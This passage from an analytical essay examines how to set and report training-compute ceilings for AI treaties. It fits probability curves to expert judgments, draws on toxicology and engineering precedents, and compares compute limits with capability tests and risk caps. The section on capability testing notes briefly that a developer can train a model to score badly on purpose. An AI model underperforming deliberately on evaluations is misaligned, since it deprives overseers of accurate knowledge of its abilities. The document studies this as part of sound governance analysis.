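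Automated AI research is also one of the capabilities that MIRI's agreement aims to prevent, and it has no clear starting point. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a later METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, though human researchers still controlled the work. One analyst could count those models as safe because they didn't run the research on their own, while another could say that the onset had already passed, and the two would then apply opposite formulas.

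Anthropic had not released the systems behind the acceleration. It had built them over the previous six months and finished training them between July and October 2026. METR separately identified an unreleased model from 2022. An outsider who updates only on the public record therefore misses some observations, which may well be the most informative ones.

### Missing compute figures

Even a sound verdict on a model is of limited use if the model's training compute is unknown. Developers rarely publish that figure, so Epoch AI estimates it from what they do reveal. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which spans almost an order of magnitude. For Claude Opus 4, it gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate speculative.

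A model's release date can't substitute for an estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training. These estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. That is the right quantity for a ceiling on single runs, but it understates the compute a developer needs to find the training recipe.

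The frontier has probably moved well past Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so another year of growth would have taken the largest run from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run is still one from 2025, more likely because developers keep their compute secret than because scaling has stopped. If a run that large did take place, and the analyst had ideal evidence that nothing up to that level was dangerous, she could discard another 6.7% of the probability remaining in her lognormal distribution.

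OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, but doesn't give the total training compute. At the speed MIRI assumes for Nvidia's H100, about 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 chips would pass 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The actual chips may have been faster, the developers would not have kept them fully busy, and the length of the run isn't public, so this calculation shows only that the total could easily have exceeded Grok 4's.

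OpenAI also placed Astra at the Critical level of its scale for cyber capabilities, the first of its models to reach it. If an analyst defines dangerous capability as hacking at that level, Astra is a dangerous model, and the onset lies at or below the compute used to train it. If her running example described that capability, the lognormal's risk at 10^24 FLOP would be 19% if Astra took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 13% if it took 2.5 × 10^27. For an analyst concerned with superintelligence, Astra counts as a model that isn't dangerous, and the onset lies above its compute. OpenAI itself has no settled answer on whether Astra is AGI. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes it has reached AGI, but that he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

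### Better algorithms reopen the tail

All these updates apply only to the algorithms of a given date. Suppose ideal evidence showed that no run up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a dangerous system with today's methods. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then carry no risk today. It would sit 2.7 orders of magnitude below the level shown to be safe, but better algorithms narrow that gap a little each year.

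How fast they close it is in dispute. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year, and adds that the trend in more recent data looks much faster. The 60-fold figure at the top of the range in *The Closing Window* comes from a later MIRI analysis, of December 2025. Estimates that high measure how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones' benchmark scores. They may be too high, because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. Estimates based on pre-training alone are too low, because they leave out gains from post-training and from distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs).

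| Fall in compute needed, per year | OOM per year | Years until a 10^24 run matches 5 × 10^26 today | Years until a 10^22 run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 16-fold | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The middle rate only illustrates a case between the extremes. Once a permitted run matches the cleared level, its risk rises at the hazard per OOM. Under the lognormal, the first year after that point adds about 4% at the slow rate, 12% at the middle rate and 20% at the fast one. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after it was written. Two years at the fast rate would use up the whole margin and leave a risk of 8% on the day the agreement took effect, unless larger models trained in the meantime had turned out to be safe.

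These calculations assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale and for every capability. Some improvements may help large runs more than small ones, and then a 10^24 run would catch up more slowly. Distillation is a further complication because it helps a small model match a larger one that already exists, so it can't give a small model superintelligence before a larger model has it.

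The historical rates may also be too low for the years ahead. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that Anthropic's acceleration "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor of 1.9, the 5.7 years at the slow rate would shrink to 3.0. OpenAI thinks it is conceivable that many fundamental advances in pre-training will come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as its models' advances in mathematics had just done. It attributes the steep improvement in its own scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

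Restrictions on research could slow the erosion. If inspectors can keep new algorithms out of monitored runs, as MIRI intends, the table's figures for 10^22 apply instead of those for 10^24, which adds between one and four years. Slowing the research itself would lengthen these times proportionally, so halving the orders of magnitude gained per year would double every figure in the table.

*The Closing Window* argues that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need such restrictions. In the scheme it describes, authorities would track the researchers able to advance the frontier, who are still fairly few, and interview them regularly about their work. The scheme could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if states ran secret programmes. A state without a secret programme would find it hard to prove this to its rivals, for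 the same reason that it would hesitate to open its military data centres. Watching human researchers would also achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves. The paper classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

### Harm from models that are already small

People already do harm with models that take little compute to run. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and measured how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. For a score of 35%, the size required fell about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke down past cases of online harm, such as an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit vote and a business email scam, into the texts, images and audio clips each would require, and measured the compute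 needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion parameters. Even on the highest estimates, ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would be enough for any of the campaigns, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

Puri also asked whether regulators could stop such campaigns by lowering their compute limits. He found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customers' calls, needed more compute than any of the attacks, so a limit low enough to block the attacks would also block that work. He acknowledges that benchmark scores can overstate a model's abilities, and that no one has yet fully proven that models this small could carry out the campaigns well.

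The tenfold fall is in parameters, so entering it in the table as a rate of algorithmic progress would be a mistake. A model that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's ceiling. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would take 8 × 10^22, which would be allowed with approval. Puri cites an experiment in which models as small as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For fraud and political manipulation, the onset of danger is therefore probably already below every proposed ceiling. This is little evidence about superintelligence at 10^24 FLOP, but it means that an analyst who defines danger broadly will find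 no ceiling that meets a 1% tolerance.

### Precedents from toxicology and structural engineering

Other fields have had to estimate small risks from curves fitted to larger ones. Toxicologists feed a chemical to groups of animals at high doses, record how many develop tumours, and then estimate the dose at which the risk is tiny, often one in a million. Their usual models assume each animal has a tolerance, a dose above which it falls ill, so the share of animals with tumours, as a function of dose, is a cumulative distribution like F. Two standard choices for this distribution are the lognormal and the log-logistic, which toxicologists call the probit and logit models.

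In an invented example, 10% of animals develop tumours at a dose of 30 units and 50% at a dose of 100. Three standard models, the probit, logit and Weibull curves, can all fit both points exactly. The dose at which one animal in a million develops tumours is 1.2 units on the probit curve, 0.05 on the logit and 0.02 on the Weibull, so the highest estimate is about sixty times the lowest. Most animal experiments are too small to show which curve is right.

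Larger experiments help less than one might hope. In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave a known carcinogen to some 24,000 mice in the ED01 study, named for its aim of finding the dose that causes tumours in 1% of animals. In the same mice, liver tumours rose roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare at low doses and then climbed steeply. Even if all 24,000 had received one dose and none had fallen ill, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1 in 8,000. Showing that the risk was below one in a million that way would take three million mice.

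Regulators have often responded by drawing a straight line from the lowest dose with a reliable estimate down to zero. In the invented example, this puts the one-in-a-million dose at 0.0003 units, well below the dose given by any of the three curves, so the line is the cautious choice. For compute it would be reckless, because a straight line from the running example's 10% at 10^26 FLOP gives only 0.1% at 10^24, while the smooth families give 2.7% to 4.6%. The difference arises because the animals' tolerances vary by a factor of ten or so, while the analyst's uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude, so her probabilities fall much less than proportionally as compute decreases.

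Structural engineers have the same problem with the strength of materials, and call it tail sensitivity. In another invented example, a type of beam has an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15. A normal curve puts the 10th percentile at 80.8 and a lognormal puts it at 81.7, a difference that few testing programmes would detect. If the structure fails when a beam is weaker than 40 units, the normal curve gives a failure probability of 1 in 32,000 and the lognormal gives 1 in 1.5 billion. One response has been to have design codes prescribe the distribution for each quantity. Engineers can then use the resulting probabilities to compare designs, without claiming that they match the rate at which buildings collapse.

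Toxicology and engineering both have repeated observations, and their distributions describe real differences among mice and beams. A toxicologist who doubts the probit can test more animals at lower doses, and an engineer can break more beams. Danger-onset compute is one number for each capability and date. A hundred safe models above 10^24 FLOP are therefore a hundred tests of whether that number is lower than people think, many with much the same recipe, rather than a hundred observed onsets. They can reduce q, especially if their recipes differ, but they can't show whether the lower tail is lognormal or log-t. An engineer who has chosen the wrong curve will eventually see too many beams break, whereas the analyst would learn of the same mistake from a dangerous system trained within the ceiling.

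## Testing whether the recommended ceiling survives a change of family

An analyst can measure how much her recommended ceiling depends on the choice of family, even though she can't learn which family is right before a treaty takes effect. The test has four steps.

1. Fix the judgments. The analyst states a capability, a date and her percentiles, and leaves them alone for the rest of the test.
2. Vary the family. She fits several curves to the same percentiles, including one with a heavier lower tail than she expects and one with a thinner tail.
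3. Vary the decision rule. For each curve, she works out the ceiling at more than one tolerance, and again under a rule that weighs benefits against losses.
4. Report the range. She publishes the lowest and highest ceilings next to the one she recommends.

The judgments in the running example are a 10th percentile at 10^26 FLOP, a median at 10^30 and a 90th percentile at 10^34. They are invented and don't include any discount for models already trained. Such a discount would shrink the differences between families.

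### Limits that hold for any curve

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of family. The analyst puts 10% of her probability at or below 10^26, and F never falls as compute rises, so the risk at any lower ceiling is between 0 and 10%. Her three points don't narrow that range at 10^24, because a curve could pass through all of them with the whole 10% just under 10^26 or at 10^15.

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four strict ceilings, two of them at 10^27 FLOP. Her judgments imply a risk of at least 10% at that level, and it is between 15% and 20% under the four fitted curves. With a 1% tolerance, she can reject 10^27 without fitting a distribution. The choice of family matters for the other two ceilings, at 10^24 and 10^25.

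She can narrow the limits if she assumes that each OOM up to her median of 10^30 is at least as likely as the one below it, so the density over OOMs never falls before that point. The log-uniform, lognormal, log-logistic and log-t all meet this condition. The Pareto doesn't, because its density is highest at its floor, and neither does a mixture with a separate peak at low compute.

Between 10^26 and 10^30, her probability rises by 40 percentage points over four OOM, an average of 10 points per OOM. The density at 10^26 can't be higher than that, because it would then have to stay higher up to the median, and the total would exceed 40 points. Below 10^26 the density can't be higher either. So F loses at most 10 points for each OOM below 10^26:

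F(x) ≥ 10% − 10% × (26 − x), and never less than zero

The right-hand side is 5% at 10^25.5 and reaches zero at 10^25, which is exactly the log-uniform's curve. The log-uniform therefore gives the lowest possible risk at every ceiling below 10^26, among all curves that meet her judgments and rise up to the median. It is the most permissive of these curves, even though someone might choose it as the neutral option.

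The shape assumption hardly limits the risk from above, because she could spread her bottom 10% very thinly over a great many OOM. For that she needs a floor. If the onset can't lie below 10^a FLOP, the risk at a low ceiling is largest when the 10% is spread evenly between the floor and 10^26, since any other rising density would put more of it near the top:

F(x) ≤ 10% × (x − a)/(26 − a)

| Assumed floor (FLOP) | Largest possible risk at 10^24 | Lowest possible ceiling for a 1% risk |
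|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10^2.6 |
| 10^20 | 6.7% | 10^20.6 |
| 10^22 | 5.0% | 10^22.4 |
| 10^23 | 3.3% | 10^23.3 |

The highest possible ceiling for a 1% risk is 10^25.1 in every row, because the lower limit on F doesn't depend on these floors. With a floor of 10^20, the right ceiling is between 10^20.6 and 10^25.1, whatever formula she uses. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 is inside that interval, so her judgments, a rising density and this floor aren't enough to determine whether it meets a 1% tolerance.

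### Weighing the benefit of compute against the loss

A fixed tolerance takes no account of what a higher ceiling is worth. The cost-benefit rule does. Let b be the benefit of raising the ceiling by one OOM, and L the loss if the onset turns out to lie within the ceiling. With the ceiling C measured in OOM, the net value is

V(C) = bC − L × F(C)

Raising the ceiling by a small step adds b times the step in benefits and L × f(C) times the step in expected loss, where f is the density. The step is worth taking while f(C) is below b/L, so on the rising part of the curve the best ceiling is where

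f(C) = b/L

If one more OOM is worth a hundredth of the loss, the ceiling goes where the density reaches one percentage point per OOM.

Experts give this kind of reasoning mild support. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis averaged 0.59, about the same as basing them on expert opinion (0.63) or on thresholds from other industries (0.61).

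| b/L | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Log-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10^25 | 10^24.7 | 10^24.9 | 10^25.3 |
| 0.01 | 10^25 | 10^23.0 | 10^22.8 | 10^22.8 |
| 0.001 | 10^25 | 10^20.3 | 10^18.5 | 10^15.8 |

At 0.01, the three smooth families give ceilings within a quarter of an OOM of each other, although their ceilings for a fixed 1% risk are almost four OOM apart. At 0.001, the ceilings are 4.5 OOM apart. At 0.03, their order reverses, and the heavy-tailed log-t allows the largest runs. This pattern comes from the families' densities.

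| Compute (FLOP) | Lognormal, points per OOM | Log-logistic | Log-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^23 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10^20 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Each curve has the same 10% below 10^26. A heavier tail spreads that 10% further down, which leaves less of it just under 10^26. The density curves therefore have to cross somewhere, and in this example they cross near 10^23, at about one percentage point per OOM. A b/L of 0.01 puts the ceiling there, so the curves give about the same ceiling. This agreement is partly luck. If the analyst's outer percentiles were two OOM from her median instead of four, the curves would cross near 10^26.5, at about two points per OOM, and a b/L of 0.01 would put the ceiling below the crossing.

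The log-uniform's density jumps from zero to 10 percentage points per OOM at its floor, 10^25, so the rule puts the ceiling exactly there for any b/L between zero and 0.1. If b/L is above 0.1, the density never reaches it, and the rule sets no ceiling. As long as b/L stays below 0.1, changing the estimated value of AI research or cost of a catastrophe doesn't move the ceiling from where the fit put it.

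She can also start from a ceiling and use the rule to find the trade-off that would justify it. At MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, the three smooth curves have densities between 1.7 and 2.0 points per OOM. If she accepts these judgments, that ceiling is right when one more OOM is worth between a sixtieth and a fiftieth of the loss. This fraction hardly depends on the family, and people with no opinion about tails can still argue over whether it is too high.

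This b/L may well be too high if L stands for human extinction, because an extra OOM would then have to be worth almost 2% of everything extinction would destroy. With a b/L of 0.0001, the lognormal's ceiling falls to 10^18.2 and the log-t's to about ten thousand operations. On the other hand, b/L should be higher to the extent that a permitted run may never happen or may do no harm. If the chance of catastrophe given an onset within the ceiling is only one half, the expected loss halves and b/L doubles. Doubling b/L from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the three smooth ceilings to between 10^24.0 and 10^24.4. The formula also assumes that the benefit per OOM is constant, which it probably isn't.

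### Strict rules depend most on the family

Under both rules, being stricter moves the ceiling further below the lowest point the analyst has judged, where curves from different families can differ more. The effect of changing the family can look worse on the ceiling than on the risk, so she should report both.

Suppose she adopts the lognormal's ceiling for a 1% risk, 10^22.7, but the log-t describes her beliefs better. Her ceiling is then almost four OOM too high, and she has accepted a 2.9% risk instead of 1%. With a 5% tolerance, the same mistake would give her a 6.3% risk. With a 0.1% tolerance, the risk would be 1.4%, fourteen times what she intended. A government that could accept a 3% risk may reasonably say that the lognormal's ceiling has survived the test at a 1% tolerance, but the overshoot at 0.1% is too large to say the same.

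### Averaging the families or planning for the worst

If no family is clearly best, the analyst can average the risks at each ceiling across the families. She doesn't average the ceilings themselves, because the probability that the onset lies below a ceiling is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each family. With equal weights on the four families, the ceiling for a 1% risk is close to 10^22. The cost-benefit rule gives a ceiling of 10^23.4 when b/L is 0.01 and 10^19.0 when it is 0.001.

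The weights reflect how well each family describes her uncertainty. The 1% ceiling isn't very sensitive to them. If she cuts the log-t's weight from 25% to 10% and splits the difference equally among the other families, the ceiling rises by only half an OOM, to 10^22.5.

At stricter tolerances, averaging the four families gives less protection against the choice of family. At the 1% ceiling, the log-t accounts for 57% of the average risk. At a 0.1% tolerance, the ceiling is 10^14.3 and the log-t accounts for 95%. At very low tolerances, the ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the log-t, the heaviest-tailed family, and on its weight in the average.

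She can make that choice openly by planning for the worst family, which means taking the lowest ceiling from any curve on her list. For a 1% risk, that is the log-t's 10^18.9 operations. This keeps the risk within her tolerance whichever of the curves is right, but the result depends on which curves she included. If she adds a log-t with one degree of freedom, which also fits all three of her percentiles, its 1st percentile lies 41 orders of magnitude below the median, at a hundred-billionth of a single operation. A ceiling that low would make every computer on Earth illegal, even though no evidence about AI had informed the decision.

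Even a ceiling of 10^18.9 operations would prohibit ordinary work. An H100, which Scher and colleagues define as performing 990 trillion operations per second, would pass it in a little over two hours. The largest cluster their treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 of these chips, would pass it in about eight minutes, so inspectors could not check compliance without monitoring far smaller machines. If dangerous training became possible on consumer computers, Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

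### A floor, a monitored band and scheduled revision

A defender of worst-case planning can answer by arguing for a floor, based partly on the record of small models. Scher and colleagues observe that AIs trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, though they warn that research could change this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article on how regulators should use such thresholds, makes a similar point about general-purpose models below the frontier, more than 200 of which had been trained with over 10^23 FLOP when the article was published.

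These observations support a floor less firmly than they seem to. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also expect that methods other than deep learning would need far less compute, and harmless deep-learning models provide little evidence about those methods. An analyst who derives her floor from past models shouldn't also apply a discount for those models, because that would count the same evidence twice.

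A lower floor is easier to defend and still brings the ceilings much closer together. Suppose she sets it at 10^20, removes the probability below it from each smooth curve, and scales up the rest of the bottom 10% so that it still totals 10%. The ceilings for a 1% risk become 10^22.8 for the lognormal, 10^22.2 for the log-logistic and 10^21.8 for the log-t, which narrows the gap between the highest and lowest from almost four OOM to one.

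Another response is to monitor training runs in a band below the ceiling. The legal article recommends a safety buffer of this kind to allow for refinements after training. MIRI's band runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP.

| Family | Risk below 10^22 | Risk from 10^22 to 10^24 | Risk left if monitoring stops four in five dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Log-logistic | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
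| Log-t | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The probability inside the band is almost the same under all three families, so the value of monitoring hardly depends on the tail, and a drafter can defend the band to people who disagree about which family to use. The risk that remains after monitoring depends heavily on the family, because it comes mostly from the probability below the band, where there is no monitoring. The four-in-five success rate is invented, and the real rate would depend on whether inspectors can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm.

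A third safeguard is to revise the ceiling on a schedule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they stay the same while the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. The legal article suggests letting regulators change a threshold quickly and take comments afterwards. It also cites a study of US federal agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Some proposals would instead define the threshold in effective compute, indexed to a base year much as prices are adjusted for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

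The choice of family affects the first ceiling more than it affects later revisions for better algorithms. If an improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor of three for every method, then under every family the whole distribution moves down by about half an OOM, and the ceiling for any given tolerance moves down with it. Negotiators who disagree about the first ceiling could therefore still agree on a rule for adjusting it. But revision comes too late if the first ceiling was too high and someone trains the dangerous system before the first review. That is a reason to start near the low end of the range and raise the ceiling as evidence comes in, although this would delay some benefits.

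### False precision and the case for testing capabilities

Critics may object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. A late 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues lends that objection some support. The experts surveyed agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (an average of 1.23 on the same scale), and a participant in the accompanying public consultation said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." The experts had no collective view on whether an AI company should be free to deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold or whether a strict rule should forbid it.

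The objection is fair when an analyst publishes 10^22.7 on its own. The decimals here let a reader check the calculations, but we don't know enough about AI to distinguish 10^22.7 from 10^22.8. Still, a treaty with a compute ceiling has to contain some number, and leaving out the probabilities behind 10^24 hides the guesses without making the number any less exact. A range of several OOM, published with the assumptions that produce it, implies less precision than a ceiling alone. The surveyed experts also wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42) and to account for uncertainty (1.38), and an unexplained number meets neither criterion.

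A different criticism is that compute is the wrong thing to limit, and that the decision should be based on tests of what models can do. The experts leaned this way. They agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13) and that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they were close to neutral on having any training compute thresholds (0.28). A capability test measures something much closer to the danger, and it doesn't require guessing the lower tail of a distribution.

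It requires a trained model, which is why MIRI settled for compute. Even with a trained model, according to the legal article, showing that it lacks an ability is far harder than showing that it has one. Evaluators have no standard methods, outsiders struggle to verify the results, and a developer can train a model to score badly on purpose. The experts agreed that the limits of present evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that current definitions of intolerable risk are largely qualitative or based on capabilities, so a drafter would still have to turn them into something an inspector could apply.

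A duty to report or a condition on release should probably depend mainly on tests, but tests can come too late for a ban on training. In a monitored band, the compute limit determines which runs inspectors look at, and tests help them decide which of those to stop.

### Capping the risk itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping risk directly instead of using a proxy. Each leading AI company would have a limit on the existential risk it may run, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks under what conditions a government could promise both such a limit and development that does not fall too far behind a rival's.

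In the model, a company divides a growing stock of compute among serving customers, making its AI more capable and research on safety. At any moment the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't yet, is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A government that wants a low limit therefore needs enough safety knowledge by the time the final model arrives, and how fast knowledge accumulates depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

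Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments and says that they are not estimates. At full speed, a company goes from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three companies together may create a hazard of at most 4.9% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would by itself carry 57 times the permitted hazard, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months out of the 30 available before the deadline. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

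That condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, so Gan also looks for a policy that would keep both promises. In this policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, using the compute that has accumulated meanwhile to continue the safety work. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and get no service for the first 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it remains unknown whether any policy can keep both promises.

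The method resembles the test of a compute ceiling. Limits on what any policy could achieve correspond to the limits that hold for any curve, and the lowest productivity the government can't rule out corresponds to the floor. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, no strict limit could be guaranteed, just as a worst-case compute ceiling with no floor falls to zero.

A compute ceiling, however, limits the operations in one training run, which inspectors can count, whereas a risk ceiling limits the monthly rate of catastrophe, which assessors would have to judge. Gan's model assumes that they can measure it. If safety research goes more slowly than hoped, a risk ceiling keeps the hazard down by delaying development. A compute ceiling does not adjust to the progress of safety research, so the risk it permits can be higher or lower than intended.

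A monthly risk limit also allows risk to accumulate. A limit of 4.9% a month for 30 months guarantees only that the total chance of catastrophe stays below 77%. The risk accepted at a compute ceiling, F(C), is a single probability for algorithms of a given date, and it doesn't grow merely because months pass. An analyst can't convert one into the other, so a 1% monthly risk limit isn't equivalent to a 1% tolerance for F(C).

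Gan also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivities don't change, but only because the permitted hazard falls in proportion each time. If the permitted hazard stayed at 4.9% a month and the full-speed risk were 25%, with everything else the same, the formula for the necessary condition would give about 0.35 instead of 0.57. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. At the baseline limit on lost services, taking it from customers early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The condition that decides which source to use is the same in both cases, so a reader can apply it without settling how likely catastrophe is.

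### A template for reporting a ceiling

Recent papers on AI agreements and thresholds have begun to state what their inputs are based on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same AI Futures Project scenario to agreements between countries, states that its baseline figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, and reports a 25% catastrophe risk alongside the 75%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which derives common thresholds for dangerous capabilities from expected harm, separates inputs based on outside evidence from those that experts have yet to supply.

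A proposal for a compute ceiling could state the capability, the date of the algorithms and the percentiles, then do the same in five lines. The entries below come from the running example. The floor is the most influential assumption. Raising it from 10^20 to 10^25 would raise the lognormal's ceiling by 2.3 OOM, and removing it would lower the bottom of the range by 2.9 OOM.

| Entry | Running example |
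|---|---|
| Family | Lognormal, on the view that many separate factors determine the compute needed; ceiling 10^22.8 FLOP |
| Floor | 10^20 FLOP, assumed for illustration |
| Tolerance | 1% risk that the onset lies at or below the ceiling |
| Range across families | 10^21.8 (log-t) to 10^25.1 (log-uniform); from 10^20.6 for any curve that rises up to the median |
| Assumption that moves it most | The floor: 10^25.1 if nothing below 10^25 could be dangerous; as low as 10^18.9 with no floor |
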